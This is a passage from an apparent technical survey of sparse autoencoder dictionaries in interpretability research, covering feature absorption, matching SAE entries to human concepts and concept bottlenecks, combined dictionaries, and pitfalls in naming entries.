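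Absorption also appeared. In an SAE with 512 entries, the entry for texts beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 entries, these figures fell to 24% and 34%, because "ab" and "ap" had their own entries. The general concept returned in the largest SAEs, as the theory predicts. This drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many entries at once as the largest, so the main cause was too tight a limit on how many entries could be active.

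These results show that much of a dictionary can be stable, but the remaining 30% of directions had no lasting counterpart. Both models produce vectors for whole texts, so the tests are weak evidence about the layers of a model that writes text. The theory also ranks concepts by how common they are, not by how much they affect the output, so a rare concept that determines the output in a few important cases could be among the last to appear. Even common concepts can be hard to find if their directions are small, as with the repeated names that SAEs missed in GPT-2 Small.

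### Looking for human concepts in learned dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues looked for labelled bird attributes and everyday objects in SAEs with 128 to 4,096 entries. For each attribute, they used a search to choose up to three entries and predicted the attribute whenever at least one was active. Larger dictionaries produce more accidental matches, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On the birds, every SAE design scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so the activations contained information about the attributes that these small groups of entries did not capture.

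The matching rule may exaggerate the gap, because when it combines SAE entries it counts the concept as present if any one of them is active. This lets it reassemble a concept that the SAE has divided into kinds, such as the striped bellies of different species, but it can't build "striped belly" from an entry for stripes and an entry for bellies, since both would have to be active.

Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. As top-k SAEs grew to 2,048 entries, they matched the bird attributes better, but the matched entries became much worse at responding to picture edits that changed only that attribute. Some of these entries presumably tracked features that merely tend to occur with the attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size for this reason.

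Rocchi and colleagues compared directions instead of labels. They trained concept bottleneck models and SAEs on the same image activations, then tested whether weighted sums of SAE directions, with no negative weights, could rebuild the bottleneck's concept vectors. These sums form a cone. In the animal example, the third dictionary's cone doesn't contain "dog" on its own, because $(0,1)$ equals $(1,1)$ minus $(1,0)$, which requires a negative weight. The closest vector in the cone is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, whose squared length is half that of the target, so the coverage is 0.5.

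Coverage is a poor measure by itself. On bird images with a ResNet-50, a trained top-k SAE had a coverage of 0.25 and an untrained one had 0.65. In the earlier example of three arrows 120 degrees apart, sums of the arrows with non-negative weights reach every point in the plane, whatever the arrows mean. Random directions are likewise spread out enough to rebuild almost anything.

A better test used a linear formula to predict the bottleneck's concept values from the SAE's values. On ImageNet, with the same kind of network, the formula explained 71% of the variance for the trained SAE and 32% for the untrained one. On the birds, the figures were 96% and 85%. Yet on individual bird pictures, the most active SAE entries seldom matched the most active human concepts (F1 score 0.09). The trained SAE had kept the information about the human concepts but spread it over many entries.

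A mismatch between the SAE and the bottleneck can also come from the bottleneck. The main experiments used a jointly trained bottleneck, whose concept values can leak other information, so its vector for a concept may encode more than that concept. Rocchi and colleagues treat the bottleneck as a partial reference rather than the ground truth, and report similar conclusions with other kinds of bottleneck.

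### Missing concepts and a combined dictionary

Kulkarni and colleagues asked how many of the concepts users might want are present in their SAE, which has 65,536 entries. Their naming tool assigned each entry a concept from a given list, and they counted the concepts it assigned at least once.

| List | Concepts | Share assigned to an entry |
|---|---|---|
| textures, objects and other visual concepts | 1,197 | 96.3% |
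| first list related to ImageNet | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| second list related to ImageNet | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| common English words, short list | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| common English words, long list | 20,000 | 28.0% |

The researchers emphasise that 27% to 45% of the concepts related to ImageNet were missing, although they had trained the SAE on ImageNet. But the counts depend heavily on the tool. If "sofa" and "couch" both describe an entry well, the tool assigns only one of them, and the other counts as missing. An assigned name is also weak evidence that the SAE contains the concept, because a tool that assigned names at random to 65,536 entries would use practically every name on the first four lists and about 96% of the long list. The table therefore shows how varied the assigned names are, which is only a rough guide to which concepts the SAE contains.

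Their remedy combines learned and human-chosen concepts. They kept only the 30,000 SAE entries that scored best for naming and steering. They then took a human-chosen list, removed the concepts those entries already covered, and trained a small bottleneck to represent the others. A second CLIP model supplied the labels, so nobody had to annotate pictures. The SAE entries and the bottleneck together reconstruct the activation.

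| Entries | Fit with the assigned name | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| SAE entries that were kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| added human-chosen concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| combined dictionary | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the averages comes from discarding weak entries, and some improvement was guaranteed because the researchers used these scores to choose which entries to keep. The added concepts fit their names best but steer less well than the retained SAE entries. Their main benefit is that a user can put a concept on the list and know which entry is meant to represent it. A concept missing from both the list and the SAE will also be missing from the bottleneck.

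In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026), Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues found that predefined elements described image data less efficiently than learned ones. They rebuilt 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits from sparse combinations of elements. The mean squared error was 0.017 with 800 learned elements and 0.032 with about 10,000 predefined Gabor filters, which are small striped patches with a set angle, size and position.

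The comparison is only an analogy for lists of human concepts, because it uses pixels instead of a network's activations, and the filters are mathematical patterns that nobody labelled. Each picture has only 784 pixels, so 10,000 filters could probably rebuild it almost perfectly without the sparsity penalty. The higher error therefore shows that a few filters describe a digit less well than a few learned strokes do. However, every filter has a known angle and position that an explanation can refer to directly, while somebody has to interpret the learned strokes.

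### Errors in the names

People also have to interpret an SAE's entries using existing words. The tool used by Kulkarni and colleagues can only choose names from its list, so an entry for something not on the list gets the nearest available name. One entry that it named "file cabinet" made LLaVA answer "fax". A language model that writes its own descriptions is less restricted, but each description still has to cover the examples it is given.

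An entry may have no single meaning. In one of Peng and colleagues' smaller SAEs, an entry was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. These texts share the word "transform" but not a subject, and the largest SAE had separate entries for the films and the electrical device. An entry can also have a clear meaning but represent only part of a curved concept. For example, an entry that is active for 1987, 1997 and 2007 could be named "years ending in 7", which is accurate but hides its role in a larger representation of time. Bhalla and colleagues warn that reading entries in isolation can also suggest meanings that aren't there.

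Replacing an entry with its name can change the result of a study. Suppose an entry is active on 200 headlines and a language model names it "protest", but the name fits only 150 of those headlines and also fits 100 others. Anyone who relabels the headlines by the name is now studying those 250 headlines instead of the original 200. If the 50 headlines that the name missed were the ones that attracted readers, the entry predicts engagement, but "protest" may not.

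Relabelling would show that the hypothesis failed, but it can't show what the 50 headlines had in common. From this point on, "protest" is a chosen concept, defined by a word and located with labels, even though an algorithm suggested it. Schut and colleagues avoided this step by teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts through example positions.
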